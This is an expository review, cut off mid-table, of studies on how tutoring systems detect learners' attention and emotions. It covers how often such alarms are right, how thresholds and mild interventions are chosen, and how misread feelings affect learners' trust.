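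How much higher the score could go is unclear. Ten people with experience of analysing emotion judged 50 of the clips and matched the official label only 46% of the time. The model's exact score over the full set was similar, but it made more large mistakes, coming within one level of the label 79% of the time, compared with 89% for the people.

The researchers then used the model to look for unreliable labels. They accepted the 543 labels that matched the model's answer and rejected the other 528. A specialised detector they had trained in the usual way was 87% accurate on the accepted clips and 50% accurate on the rejected ones. The researchers took this as evidence that the rejected labels were noisier.

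In the paper's own human test, people matched the rejected labels more often (50.5%) than the accepted ones (42%). With only 50 clips, this is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that the model and the detector had the same biases. If so, removing the rejected clips would make the remaining data easier for software without making it more accurate.

The researchers kept the rejected clips when they trained a new detector. When the model and the label differed by one level, they held the clip back for a second stage of training and split the label between the two answers. A clip that experts called "engaged" and the model called "barely engaged" might count as 70% "engaged" and 30% "barely engaged". On the expert-labelled clips, this changed the detector's accuracy by between −0.75 and +1.21 percentage points, depending on the features it used. Gains were larger on a smaller dataset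 where learners had rated their own engagement.

### What classmates are doing

A student who turns to a neighbour may be avoiding work during a lecture or doing what the teacher asked during a discussion. Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested whether information about classmates helps a language model tell the difference. One model labelled each student's actions in three-second steps. The language model, Gemma 2 9B, then used a text list of those actions and information about what most of the class was doing to classify the student as engaged or disengaged.

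The data came from 11 students in three university lectures. Experts judged 55 of the 455 two-minute clips to show disengagement.

| Information given to Gemma 2 9B | Precision for disengagement | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's actions only | 44% | 62% | 0.51 |
| Student's and classmates' actions | 52% | 53% | 0.52 |

Adding the classmates barely changed the F1 score, but judging from the figures, it reduced false alarms from about 43 to 27 and caused about five more disengaged clips to be missed. That might be a good trade-off for a tutor whose interruptions annoy people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the actions instead, precision with classmates included was 43%.

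More accurate action labels would help only partly. When people labelled the actions by hand, precision rose to 67%, so a third of the alarms were still wrong. Abdelkawy and colleagues explain that their categories did not separate doodling from taking notes, and that some daydreaming students were labelled "listening" because they sat as if they were paying attention.

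## From a doubtful estimate to an interruption

A detector's estimate doesn't affect a student until the tutor acts on it. Suppose the student with the equation is now watching an explanation of brackets. Every half-minute the detector estimates the probability that her mind has wandered, giving 0.35, then 0.45, then 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the tutor interrupts her once. With a threshold of 0.4 it interrupts her twice, and with 0.7 it doesn't interrupt her at all. The designer who picks the threshold is therefore deciding how often the tutor will interrupt students who are paying attention and how often it will miss students who aren't.

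### How many interruptions are right

Three numbers determine how often an alarm is right: the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of attentive moments that the detector wrongly flags. In 100 moments, the student's mind wanders in 100 × *b*, and the detector catches 100 × *b* × *r* of those. She is attentive in the other 100 × (1 − *b*), and the detector flags 100 × (1 − *b*) × *f* of them by mistake. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all the alarms, so the hundreds cancel:

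precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The benchmark by Bodonhelyi and colleagues includes webcam recordings from New Hampshire homes, which give an idea of what to expect from ordinary equipment. Learners' minds were wandering in about 31 of every 100 moments. The best model had a recall of 83%, so it caught about 26 of these and missed 5. Its precision was 37%, so it also flagged about 43 of the 69 moments when learners were attentive, a false-alarm rate of about 62%.

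A tutor that interrupted at 69 out of 100 moments, picked at random, would catch about 21 of the 31 lapses. The detector catches about five more, but it requires the learner to sit in front of a camera.

Published precision figures can look much better than this. *Zone out no more* (2017), by D'Mello, Mills and colleagues, reports a precision of 72.2% for a detector that used a research eye tracker on people reading a text, but that figure averages the precision of the "wandering" and "not wandering" verdicts, with more weight on the more common one. Readers reported mind wandering on 32% of pages. The detector flagged 71.5% of those pages and wrongly flagged 34.6% of the rest. The formula then gives a precision of 49% for the alarms. On a more gripping text, where minds wandered on only 10% of pages, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give 19%. The researchers chose a Victorian book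 about soap bubbles partly because it was dull, and they warn that the detector might need retraining for other texts.

### What a stricter threshold buys

This table shows roughly how a stricter threshold would change those figures. The top row repeats the New Hampshire result. The other two rows are estimates that assume the model's scores for attentive and wandering moments form overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the AUC of 0.62 reported in the benchmark.

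| Threshold | Alarms per 100 moments | Lapses caught | Attentive moments interrupted | Lapses missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69 | 26 | 43 | 5 | 37% |
| Medium | 40 | 16 | 24 | 15 | 40% |
| High | 18 | 8 | 10 | 23 | 44% |

Raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one prevents about three quarters of the needless interruptions. But the detector then misses about three quarters of the lapses, and more than half of the remaining alarms are still wrong. With a detector this weak, a higher threshold reduces interruptions but gives learners little more reason to believe them.

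### What each mistake costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Call the harm of interrupting an attentive student *c*, and the harm of leaving a wandering one alone *m*. If the probability of wandering is *p*, interrupting is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

p × m > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c ÷ (c + m)

If a needless question does a quarter as much harm as an uncorrected lapse, the tutor should ask whenever *p* is above 0.2. If the tutor scolds instead, and an undeserved scolding does four times as much harm as a lapse, it should wait until *p* is above 0.8. The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that students' minds are wandering in 70% of the cases where the detector returns 0.7. A weak detector with accurate probabilities will rarely return a probability above 0.8, which is a good reason to make the intervention milder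 before making the threshold stricter.

Nobody has measured these harms on a common scale, but the trials give some idea of them. A needless question takes time and breaks concentration, though it may also do some good, because recalling material helps people remember it. In interviews after the *Zone out no more* trial, readers said the questions made them pay closer attention. Frequent questions can also change how people read the pages in between, as some readers began skimming for the kind of detail they expected to be asked about. Readers also found it hard to get back into the text because the question had replaced it on the screen.

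An undeserved reproach is probably worse. GazeTutor, a biology tutor with an eye tracker, classed learners as inattentive if they looked away from both the tutor and the picture for five seconds. It then interrupted itself mid-sentence with remarks such as "I'm over here you know". A student who had closed her eyes to concentrate would have heard the same remark. According to the review by D'Mello and colleagues, 48 learners did better on questions that needed deep reasoning when the tutor reacted to their gaze. However, the review reports that the benefit went mainly to learners with high scholastic aptitude, and that those with low aptitude learned somewhat less. The trial could not establish whether mistaken reproaches contributed to that.

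A miss is the least visible mistake, because the student gets the lesson that an ordinary tutor would have given her. How much she loses depends on how long the missed state lasts. Frustration is associated with poorer learning when it lasts a long time, and *Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training* (DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues, 2017) gives a minute or more as an example of a long spell. A lasting state also gives the detector more chances to catch it. If the detector catches half of real episodes at each check and its errors are independent, it will miss three checks in a row only one time in eight. But the errors may well not be independent, because a student whose glasses confuse the camera at the first check will still be wearing them at the third.

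Missed detections can also take away most of a tutor's chances to help. UNC-ITSpoke, a spoken physics tutor, monitored students' voices for uncertainty. When an answer was right but sounded unsure, it added an explanation or follow-up questions. D'Mello and colleagues describe a trial with 72 learners in which those who got this extra help learned slightly more than those who got none or got it at random, but the difference was not significant. They attribute much of this to detection errors, which left the tutor with fewer occasions to adapt.

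### Interventions that do little harm when the detector is wrong

Hutt, Krasich and colleagues, in *Breaking out of the Lab*, assumed that their gaze detector would often be wrong. In their earlier test of it in GuruTutor, about a third of its live alarms were right. They wanted responses that would "fail soft", meaning that a student who received one by mistake would lose very little.

To find out what might work, the researchers first interviewed 25 high-school students who had just tried the tutor. Of these, 36% said it helped them pay attention when a teacher said their name, and another 20% mentioned reminders of a coming test. Three biology teachers then spent half a day with the researchers. They agreed that saying a student's name helps, and also suggested asking a question on the current material or briefly summarizing the lesson so far.

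The tutor can either say something like "Let's go back over that," warn that the material will be in the quiz and repeat the last point, or ask a question about that point. Half the time it adds the student's first name. It doesn't accuse the student of anything in either case, and an attentive student hears something she already knows or answers an easy question. The tutor never cuts into its own speech or interrupts a student who is typing, and it waits at least 90 seconds between interventions.

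Even mild interventions needed adjustment. Of 14 undergraduates who tried an early version, some found the interruptions abrupt and others didn't notice them. The researchers lengthened the pause before each one and reworded the phrases. Five school students who tried the revised version complained less about interruptions but found some of the wording odd. After further changes, 13 pupils in a classroom pilot said they noticed the interventions but did not find them disruptive.

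The tutor also avoids a single fixed threshold. In the first version, it never intervened when the estimate was below 0.05 and always did so above 0.7, provided the other rules allowed it. In between, the estimate set the probability of an intervention, so an estimate of 0.45 gave a 45% chance. *Zone out no more* used a similar method because any fixed threshold gave some readers a great many questions and others almost none. The method spreads interventions more evenly, but the tutor will sometimes interrupt at 0.3 and hold back at 0.6, so a smaller share of its interruptions will be right than if it acted only on its highest estimates.

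Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, made their system for readers more cautious in another way. It averaged its estimates over a section of three to five pages and intervened only at the end of the section, when it asked the reader to explain the main idea in her own words. One odd page therefore counted for less, and the question did not interrupt an explanation in the text. Software marked the answers, so the system could make a second mistake, and early testers who thought they had been partly right resented being told they were wrong. The researchers replaced "That's incorrect" with "Not quite!" and gave neutral feedback to a wider range of middling answers.

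The gentlest option may be not to interrupt. D'Mello, Mills and colleagues suggest marking the doubtful pages and offering them for review later. After a false alarm, the reader would then just take a second look at a page she had already understood.

### Does it help to ask at the right moment?

Questions and repetition help people learn whether or not their minds have wandered, so a tutor with a useless detector could beat an ordinary tutor just by asking more questions. To separate the detector's value from that of the questions, researchers can use a yoked control, which pairs each person in the control group with someone in the intervention group. If the detector prompts a question for the first reader on page 10, her partner also gets a question on page 10, whatever his state of mind. Any difference between the groups should then come from timing the questions to the reader's detected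 attention.

*Zone out no more* used this design with 104 undergraduates, who read 57 pages on surface tension. When the system intervened, it asked a multiple-choice question about the page. If readers got it wrong, the system encouraged them to reread and then asked a second question. Readers received 16 interventions on average. Afterwards, the two groups did about equally well on test questions they had not seen before, with 57.6% correct in the intervention group and 58.1% in the control group.

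The researchers then divided the pages by whether the detector's estimate of each reader's mind wandering was above or below the median for that reader's group.

| Who had a high estimate on the page | Intervention readers' score | Control readers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| Control reader only | 64.3% | 48.9% |
| Intervention reader only | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Both | 52.2% | 51.5% |

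Only the second row shows a significant difference (*d* = 0.47), and on its own it might just mean that attentive readers remember more than inattentive ones. In that row, only the control reader's mind seemed to wander, and she scored 15 points lower than her partner. The system was less likely to ask her a question because it was tracking him. In the third row, where only the intervention reader's mind seemed to wander, a question was more likely, and he scored just 3 points lower than his partner. This fits the idea that a timely question makes up for much of the learning lost to mind wandering. But the researchers tested each row separately and not the difference between the two gaps, and the result comes from dividing up a trial that had shown no overall benefit.

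Mills and colleagues used the same text and the same kind of pairing, but asked harder questions and added a second test a week later. They recruited 113 people and analysed 35 pairs, because many people did not return for the second test. Readers had to explain a concept about five times on average. The intervention group improved their explanations more after rereading, which suggests that the system had interrupted them when their understanding needed repair.

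The groups did not differ on the tests straight after reading. A week later, the intervention group scored slightly higher on factual questions (55.9% against 52.9%) and on questions that required inference (43.6% against 39.4%), but neither difference was significant. The researchers then left out the 19% of questions about material that came before each pair's first intervention. The gaps widened to about six points on both kinds of question, with effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.31, and both became significant (*p* = 0.031 and 0.040). Leaving those questions out was reasonable, because the two groups had been treated identically up to that point. Still, the positive result depends on that choice and is only just significant.

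### The classroom trial

Hutt and colleagues tested their tutor in two studies with 287 students at a large public high school in the American Midwest. The first study, with 103 students, was mainly a check that the system worked. The average estimate of mind wandering fell from 0.60 in the ten seconds before an intervention to 0.10 in the ten seconds after it. The interventions may not have caused this drop, because the tutor intervened mostly when the estimate was high, and an unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a lower one anyway. The study had no usable control group to show how far the estimates would have fallen without an intervention.

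In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 184 students to a tutor that responded to their gaze (107 students), a tutor that intervened at moments unrelated to their gaze (41) or a tutor that never intervened (36). Each student studied three biology topics for about 15 minutes apiece and took a test after each one. Three weeks later, they filled in the gaps in a summary of each topic from memory. The setting was realistic, and late arrivals, early departures and a search of one class by drug-sniffing dogs spoiled 44 of the 552 sessions.

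The groups did equally well on the immediate tests. Three weeks later, students who had known little about a topic remembered more of it if they had received exactly one gaze-based intervention. Students who had received more than one did not benefit, nor did those who had started with average or better knowledge. Hutt and colleagues suggest that students who needed several interventions may have been uninterested in the topic, and that a gentle intervention would not change that.

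The number of interventions was not random, because the detector triggered more of them for students whose minds seemed to wander more. The main analysis also left out the 155 sessions in which the gaze-based tutor never intervened, but kept the full control groups. The students who received exactly one intervention were therefore a selected group, and they may have differed from the control students in ways the pretest did not detect.

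The group with no interventions also makes it possible to check whether needless interruptions are worse than none, which the yoked trials cannot show. Students in all the groups gave similar answers about their interest, effort, competence, tension and how much they valued the activity. So the trial found no sign that mild interventions, many of them presumably mistaken, put students off. With only 36 students in the group with no interventions, it could have missed a small effect.

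Together, the three trials make it plausible that an unreliable detector can help people learn, although none found an overall benefit on an immediate test. A rough calculation shows why the effects are so small. If half the alarms in *Zone out no more* were right, about 8 of a reader's 16 questions came when her mind had wandered. Her partner's questions were not timed to his attention, so with a base rate of 32%, about 5 of them would have been well timed by chance. The two readers therefore differed by only about three well-timed questions. The mistimed questions did little harm because they were ordinary study questions. If the same detector had triggered reproaches instead, about eight per reader would have been undeserved.

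None of the three trials measured trust. The motivation questions in the classroom trial came closest, but they were about the activity and the students themselves, not about whether the tutor was competent or well-meaning. Readers in the two reading trials had little chance to trust or distrust the detector. In *Zone out no more*, they learned about the tracking only at the end, and Mills and colleagues warned readers to expect questions without explaining what prompted them. A reader whose attention the system had misjudged saw only another quiz question. This is how a low-harm intervention is supposed to work, but it means we can't learn from these trials how learners react when they know that the tutor has misread them.

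### Sympathy, encouragement and displeasure

Messages about a learner's feelings make the tutor's judgement more obvious. When the emotion-sensitive AutoTutor detected mild boredom, it said, "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes," and promised to help. A student who was enjoying the physics might find that odd. In the 84-learner trial, this tutor was less effective than the ordinary one for students who already knew a good deal, and the difference appeared in the first half-hour. One possible reason is that the tutor offered these students sympathy they didn't need.

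D'Mello and colleagues also report that learners came to see both versions of AutoTutor as more like a human tutor over time, and that this change was larger for the emotion-sensitive version and predicted learning. Seeing a tutor as humanlike is closer to trusting it than anything the attention trials measured, but it isn't the same. The trial also had no group that received the same messages at random, so it can't separate the value of detecting emotions from the value of a friendlier tutor.

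DeFalco and colleagues came closer to making that separation, partly by accident. Observers watched 119 cadets at the US military academy at West Point learn battlefield first aid in a computer game, and noted frustration in 4.2% of their observations. The researchers used these notes to train one detector on the game's activity log and another on posture. Both were weak, with kappas of 0.105 and 0.061 respectively.

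In the next experiment, with 124 cadets, the log detector triggered a message when its estimate reached 0.5, at most once in each of five scenarios. To ensure some frustration, the researchers used an unwinnable scenario twice. Some cadets got messages meant to build confidence, such as "Difficult doesn't mean impossible." Others got messages about the value of the training or about being a soldier. One control group got historical facts, and another got no messages.

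Cadets who received the confidence messages improved by 1.17 points on a 20-question test, compared with 0.68 for those who got facts and 0.43 for those who got nothing. Both differences were significant, although each group had only about 25 people. The experiment does not show that the detector contributed anything, because no group received the confidence messages at times other than when it reported frustration. It did so more than six times per cadet on average, but equipment failures cut short the observations that might have shown how many of those reports were right.

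Messages about the value of the training had an uneven effect. The eight cadets who rated themselves low on perseverance gained 2.5 points, while the 18 who rated themselves higher lost 0.2, which was not a significant change. DeFalco and colleagues wonder whether determined cadets found the messages unnecessary or annoying. The groups are very small, but the result suggests that an encouraging message meant as a mild intervention may irritate some students.

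The last experiment compared three ways of triggering the confidence messages: the log detector, the posture detector and a fixed timetable. The log detector sent a message to nearly every cadet in two of the three scenarios. The posture detector had worked in piloting but never sent a message during the experiment. In practice, the researchers compared messages for nearly everyone, messages for everyone at about the same times, and no messages. Learning did not differ significantly between the three groups. Observers never saw frustration in 38% of the log-detector group, so many of these cadets may have been encouraged to overcome a feeling they didn't have. The researchers suggest that this shorter version of the game was not frustrating enough for the messages to matter, but the earlier benefit may also have been a fluke.

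*Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* describes Scooter the Tutor, an animated character added to a mathematics tutor. When students seem to be gaming the system, Scooter shows displeasure rather than sympathy and gives them extra exercises on the material they skipped. Students gamed less with Scooter, and those who received many of the exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did. The displeasure and the exercises came together, so it isn't clear which caused these results. The exercises are the safer of the two, because a student whom the software wrongly flags still gets some practice.

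Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics*, compared students using a tutor on scatterplots with and without Scooter, an animated character that shows disapproval. The two groups' emotions, and the way one emotion followed another, were very similar. This suggests that Scooter's disapproval did not upset the class as a whole, but a comparison of whole groups could easily miss the reaction of a few honest students who worked through every step and still met with disapproval.

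## When learners notice that the tutor is wrong about them

The mild interventions in the attention trials did not mention the student's state of mind, but a language-model tutor may comment on it directly. Suppose the student working on 3(x − 2) = 12 frowns in concentration and the tutor writes, "I can see this bracket is confusing you." She knows she isn't confused. It is hard to say how this affects her trust, because most of the evidence comes from studies of robots, mood-reading software and automated aids rather than tutors.

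### Why a misreading differs from a wrong answer

A student needs no expertise to notice that a tutor has misread her emotions, because she has direct evidence of how she feels. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, describe users as the experts on their own emotions, since "only the user has the ground truth of their emotions". But she can't prove the error to anyone else, as she could if the tutor had given a wrong value of x, because nobody else has that evidence.

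People vary in how much they rely on this private evidence. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) reviews research on smartwatches, which sometimes give a poor sleep score to someone who woke up rested. People with strong body awareness trusted their feelings over the data and used the device mainly to confirm what they already thought. Others trusted the device more than themselves.

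A misreading can also feel like an accusation. When a tutor remarks that a student has stopped paying attention, it implies that she has done something wrong, which a tutor's mistake in algebra does not. Even an offer of help can seem like a judgement. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text chat. Three students found it demotivating when the tutor offered to give them the answer, and one said the offer "made me feel like I wasn't close at all". The tutor had actually started making these offers because the session was running over time.

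Students' experiences with software that tries to detect AI-written essays give some idea of how they react to false accusations. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) examines Reddit posts in which students described the burden of proving their innocence and their anxiety about future assignments. The comparison with tutors is loose, because a charge of cheating is far more serious than a remark about boredom. People with a grievance may also be more likely to post.

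A tutor's mistake about a learner may hurt more if other people hear about it. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 132 Australian university students videos of imaginary systems that tracked gaze or read facial expressions. The students preferred hints from the system to help from a teacher alerted by the system, partly because they feared embarrassment. They disliked the monitoring whichever method the system used, and they ranked autonomy and privacy above accuracy. Some distrust would therefore probably remain even if the readings were always right.

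### The steps from an error to distrust

A misreading can lower trust in this way only if the learner notices it. She will notice a false alarm if the tutor says she seems confused, but she may not if it only repeats an explanation. When the tutor misses real confusion, the error is even harder to notice. Learners may not notice errors even when the reading is on the screen, because some people believe a mood meter that moves at random.

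The learner then has to explain the error to herself. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), about 12% of responses to factual errors by chatbots blamed the user's own input, and 11% said the chatbot lacked the information it needed. When the chatbot gave a biased answer, people more often mentioned its programming or training data. A lasting loss of trust appeared in 9% of responses to factual errors, compared with 18% of responses to hallucinations, where the chatbot had made something up.

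How a learner explains the tutor's mistake probably affects what she stops trusting. If she blames the light from the window, she may ignore the tutor's remarks about her mood but keep using its help with algebra. If she decides that it can't tell thinking from struggling, she may doubt its teaching too, since a tutor that misjudges her understanding will choose the wrong hints. If she thinks the camera is there to catch her out, she may doubt the intentions of whoever installed it. Any of these could lead her to use the tutor less, although she might keep using it if she has no alternative.

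Springer and Whittaker studied how much people believe a system's reading of their emotions when it contradicts their own. Experiments with robots and automated aids have measured how far trust falls after errors, and some also tested the effect of explanations. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether a misread emotion makes learners doubt a tutor's subject teaching or its intentions.

### A robot that responds to the wrong feeling

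*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (Cramer and colleagues, 2010) reports a video experiment with 133 people. The videos showed a robot whose empathy was accurate, neutral or inaccurate, in either a positive or a negative situation. Each participant saw one of these six combinations, so about 22 people saw each.

Participants trusted the robot less when its response did not fit the person's feelings. The researchers controlled the robot's behaviour and compared separate groups, so the experiment is good evidence that a mismatched response can reduce trust.

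In negative situations, however, participants thought the robot was more empathic when it responded as if the situation were positive. Perhaps they saw its cheerfulness as an attempt to comfort the person. If so, a tutor that responds cheerfully to a frustrated student may seem kind even though it has misread her. Participants in the *MathBuddy* trial also gave higher ratings to a tutor that often misread them. High ratings for empathy are therefore poor evidence that learners trust a tutor or that it reads them correctly.

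The people in this experiment judged a robot's response to someone else, whose feelings they could not know firsthand. A learner might react more strongly to an error about herself, but she might also forgive the error if the tutor had just helped her solve a problem.

### A mood meter that shows its reasons

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested a program that judged people's feelings. They asked participants to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. As they typed, a dial called the E-meter moved towards green for positive feelings or red for negative ones.

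The program used the 600 words that best predicted mood in 6,249 earlier diary entries. Each word moved the dial up or down, regardless of context. The program's average error was about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One version showed only the dial, while the other also coloured each word to show its effect on the result, which revealed nearly everything about how the program worked.

Springer and Whittaker asked participants to rate how positive their writing was and how positive they thought a meter had judged it to be, both on a seven-point scale. They called the difference between the two ratings "expectation violation". In a first study with 12 students, those with larger differences tended to think the meter was less accurate (a correlation of −0.75). In a second study with 41 people recruited online, the correlation was −0.90 among the 23 who saw only the meter's dial. The relationship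 is partly true by definition, because someone who thinks the meter is three points out has already judged it inaccurate.

The comparison between the two versions is more informative because the researchers assigned the versions at random. The next table gives the average accuracy ratings that their statistical model predicts, where 7 means "very accurate".

| Difference between the user's rating and the meter's | Dial only | Dial and coloured words |
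|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The coloured words helped when the meter seemed badly wrong and hurt when it seemed right. Participants' comments suggest why. Some who saw only the meter thought it was reacting to their typing speed, while the colours at least showed that the program was assessing their words. One student in the first study had called the meter inaccurate, but became more forgiving after seeing that it had counted "best friend" as positive in a sentence about a friend's arrest.

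Other people accepted the overall result until they saw mistakes in the colours. The program treated "thrilled" as positive when someone had written "I was not thrilled". Another participant complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." Springer and Whittaker compare this to ordinary conversation, where people expect an explanation when something has gone wrong but find one odd otherwise.

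If a tutor wrongly tells a student that she is confused, and explains that it inferred this from her lowered brows, she may be relieved to learn that the mistake had a simple cause. But a student who had accepted the reading might remember that she also lowers her brows when she concentrates, and start to doubt the reading.

These results are about perceived accuracy. Springer and Whittaker also asked participants how trustworthy the meter was, and the typical answer was "moderately", but they did not analyse those answers in their model. The second study took 13 minutes on average, and nothing in participants' lives depended on the meter. The 41 participants are too few to determine the point at which explanations start to help.

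Seventeen of the 41 participants said they had changed their writing to influence the meter. A student could do something similar with an AI tutor by keeping her face still or looking interested. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which students who disliked monitoring said they might please or deceive the system, which would make its readings less accurate.

### Losing and regaining trust in an automated aid

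*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports the standard experiment on trust after errors, which did not involve emotion. In three studies, university students looked at slides of a military training area and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its opinion. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err increased their trust.

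A student who knows that the software often mistakes concentration for confusion has a reason to explain the next error as a known weakness rather than a sign that the software doesn't work at all. However, explaining an error does not make the software more accurate, so it can raise trust without making that trust better calibrated.

People also judge a system more harshly when its errors seem implausible. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI system an average rating of 95 when it detected everyone, 66 when it missed people in ways that seemed plausible and 54 when the misses seemed implausible. A misread emotion may often seem implausible to the learner because she already knows what she feels. She may forget that the software is judging only from her face, and that many of the expert judges in the labelling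 studies would have made the same mistake.

*Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022) roughly tests whether errors about emotion are worse than errors in arithmetic. Participants saw the answers of a partner described as an AI, a robot or a human, then either did sums or named the emotions in photographs of faces. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. The analysis covered 156 people, 26 in each of the six groups.

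When the errors began, people lost slightly more trust in the AI than in the human. Maehigashi and colleagues report no difference between the emotion task and the arithmetic task in how far trust fell, so there is no sign here that errors about emotion are especially damaging. But participants were judging strangers' faces, so they had no private evidence against their partner's answer and no reason to feel accused by it. They also found the emotions much harder to judge than the sums.

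### When the machine responds to the wrong state

Several experiments come closer to a learner's position because participants believed a machine was detecting their own mental or physical states. In *Effects of adaptation accuracy and magnitude in affect-aware difficulty adaptation* (Novak, Hass and colleagues, 2023), 112 students did several tasks at once, such as keeping a drifting target inside a square and following spoken instructions. They wore electrodes and thought the computer was using their bodily signals to adjust the difficulty.

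The electrodes recorded nothing. Every minute, the students said how they would like the difficulty to change, supposedly so that the researchers could check the system later. The computer followed their wishes a preset share of the time, which began at between 50% and 80% and rose by 10 percentage points in each of two later rounds. This method lets researchers control the error rate without a real detector, using the participant's own preference as the ground truth.

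With each 10-point rise in accuracy, students rated their own competence 0.48 points higher on a scale from 2 to 14. They also reported more effort, but no change in enjoyment or tension. Accuracy always rose as students gained practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, a system that keeps choosing the wrong difficulty may lower learners' confidence in themselves as well as in the machine, though the main results do not include trust.

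Novak and colleagues also describe an earlier online game in which more than 40% of players dropped out, with many more leaving when accuracy was low. This is some evidence about reliance, since leaving is a behaviour. But players can quit an unpaid or unimportant online game much more easily than learners can quit a tutor that their school requires.

In a later laboratory game, McCrea, Geršak and Novak told 80 players that brain activity controlled the difficulty (*Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy*). When a larger share of the difficulty adjustments were right, players were more satisfied with them (a correlation of 0.56) and had more fun (0.46). According to the study's abstract, most players could tell apart accuracies 16.7 percentage points apart, but Novak and colleagues later wrote that players could not reliably distinguish 83.3% from 100%.

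If the later account is right, players may not notice every improvement in a detector. None of these systems told players what they were supposedly feeling, so players could mistake a wrong adjustment for an ordinary change in the game. But a tutor that comments on learners' feelings gives them something specific to reject each time it is wrong.

### Students' reactions to tutors' mistakes

Vu and colleagues compared how students reacted to mistakes by a tutor they believed was human and by one they believed was an AI. In both sessions, the students explained in plain English what short pieces of Python code did, and the same researcher typed the tutor's replies.

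The tutor sometimes marked a correct answer wrong, misunderstood a question or chose an easy problem for a student who had asked for a hard one. Students reported five such mistakes with each supposed tutor. They thought less of the tutor after noticing a mistake, but they usually played the mistake down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it.

Two students explained the tutor's mistakes by whether it was supposedly an AI or a human. One said that the AI "doesn't remember a lot", while the other excused the human tutor by saying "We humans make mistakes." Vu and colleagues saw no consistent difference in how students reacted to the two tutors, but there were too few cases to rule one out. The mistakes also arose by chance, and several students suspected that the "human" was an AI. All the mistakes concerned answers, questions or the choice of problem, so the study can't show how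 students react when a tutor misjudges their feelings.

The interviews give some clues about intentions. Eleven of the 27 students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, and some found its friendly remarks artificial. Misplaced sympathy could confirm that suspicion. But five students felt more pressure with the human tutor, and one said an AI "wouldn't judge" their mistakes. A student who sees the tutor as a machine with no opinion of her may shrug off a false remark about her attention that would hurt coming from a teacher.

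A student who trusts a tutor less may still use it as much. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students who had compared correct and incorrect explanations of electrical engineering from humans and AI. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when stuck at 2 a.m. The researchers did not track how much the students used AI, so the evidence on reliance is self-reported.

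A tutor that watches a student's face and comments on her attention takes away some of the privacy that attracted some students to AI. Students who keep using a text-only chatbot despite its factual errors might be less willing to use a tutor they think is judging them.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) analysed students' real conversations with ChatGPT and found that students tended to be less engaged after wrong or contradictory answers and more engaged after apologies. This suggests that errors can affect behaviour, but it is only a correlation. Harder questions might lead to both more errors and more students giving up.

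### The closest test with a tutor

No published experiment appears to vary how often a tutor misreads emotion or attention and then measure learners' trust. *Does It Affect You?* (Kraus, Betancourt and Minker, 2022) comes closest, comparing help triggered by the learner's face with help given at random times. It analysed results from 37 students who worked out the rules behind sets of shapes while NAO, a small humanoid robot, tutored them.

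In one round, the robot stepped in when software detected signs of confusion or frustration. In the other, it stepped in after 30 seconds, two and a half minutes or three minutes, chosen at random. The researchers divided the students into four groups. The robot waited for requests in the first group, offered a hint in the second, gave a hint without being asked in the third, and in the fourth announced the solution and selected the answer on the student's screen.

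Students had less faith in the robot when it responded to their faces than when it acted at random times (*p* = 0.042). They also tended to think it less competent, though not significantly so. The gap in trust was largest in the group where the robot took over the task. With the face trigger, these students found the robot's behaviour harder to understand and gave it an average trust rating of 5.11 out of 7, compared with 5.41 with random timing. In the other three groups, the trust ratings differed by no more than 0.10.

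This result is surprising if the software usually detected confusion correctly, because help should be more welcome when a student is stuck. The software may often have detected the wrong state. It treated raised eyebrows as a sign of frustration, but the coders in McDaniel and colleagues' AutoTutor study had agreed only on a movement at the corners of the mouth. Alternatively, the students may have been confused but wanted to finish the problem themselves. Kraus and colleagues did not check the software's readings against students' reports, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

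The statistical evidence is also weak, because the group in which the robot took over had about nine people and the researchers tested many outcomes. In the group in which the robot waited for requests, the timing rule made no difference to what the robot did, but average ratings on a measure of mental effort still differed by 0.28 between the two rounds. That difference gives an idea of the random variation, and the 0.30 gap in trust is only slightly larger, although the measures are different.

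The students also could not have objected to a specific reading. They knew that a camera was recording them, but Kraus and colleagues did not tell them beforehand that the robot was analysing their expressions, so they saw only a robot that interrupted at odd moments. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 20 people who talked to a social robot. Users often looked serious when they felt positive, so the facial software misread them, and some lost interest when the robot took the initiative at the wrong time.

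### How far the other evidence applies to tutors

The next table shows what is missing from each study.

| Study | What the system could get wrong | Did researchers control the errors? | Main outcome relevant to trust |
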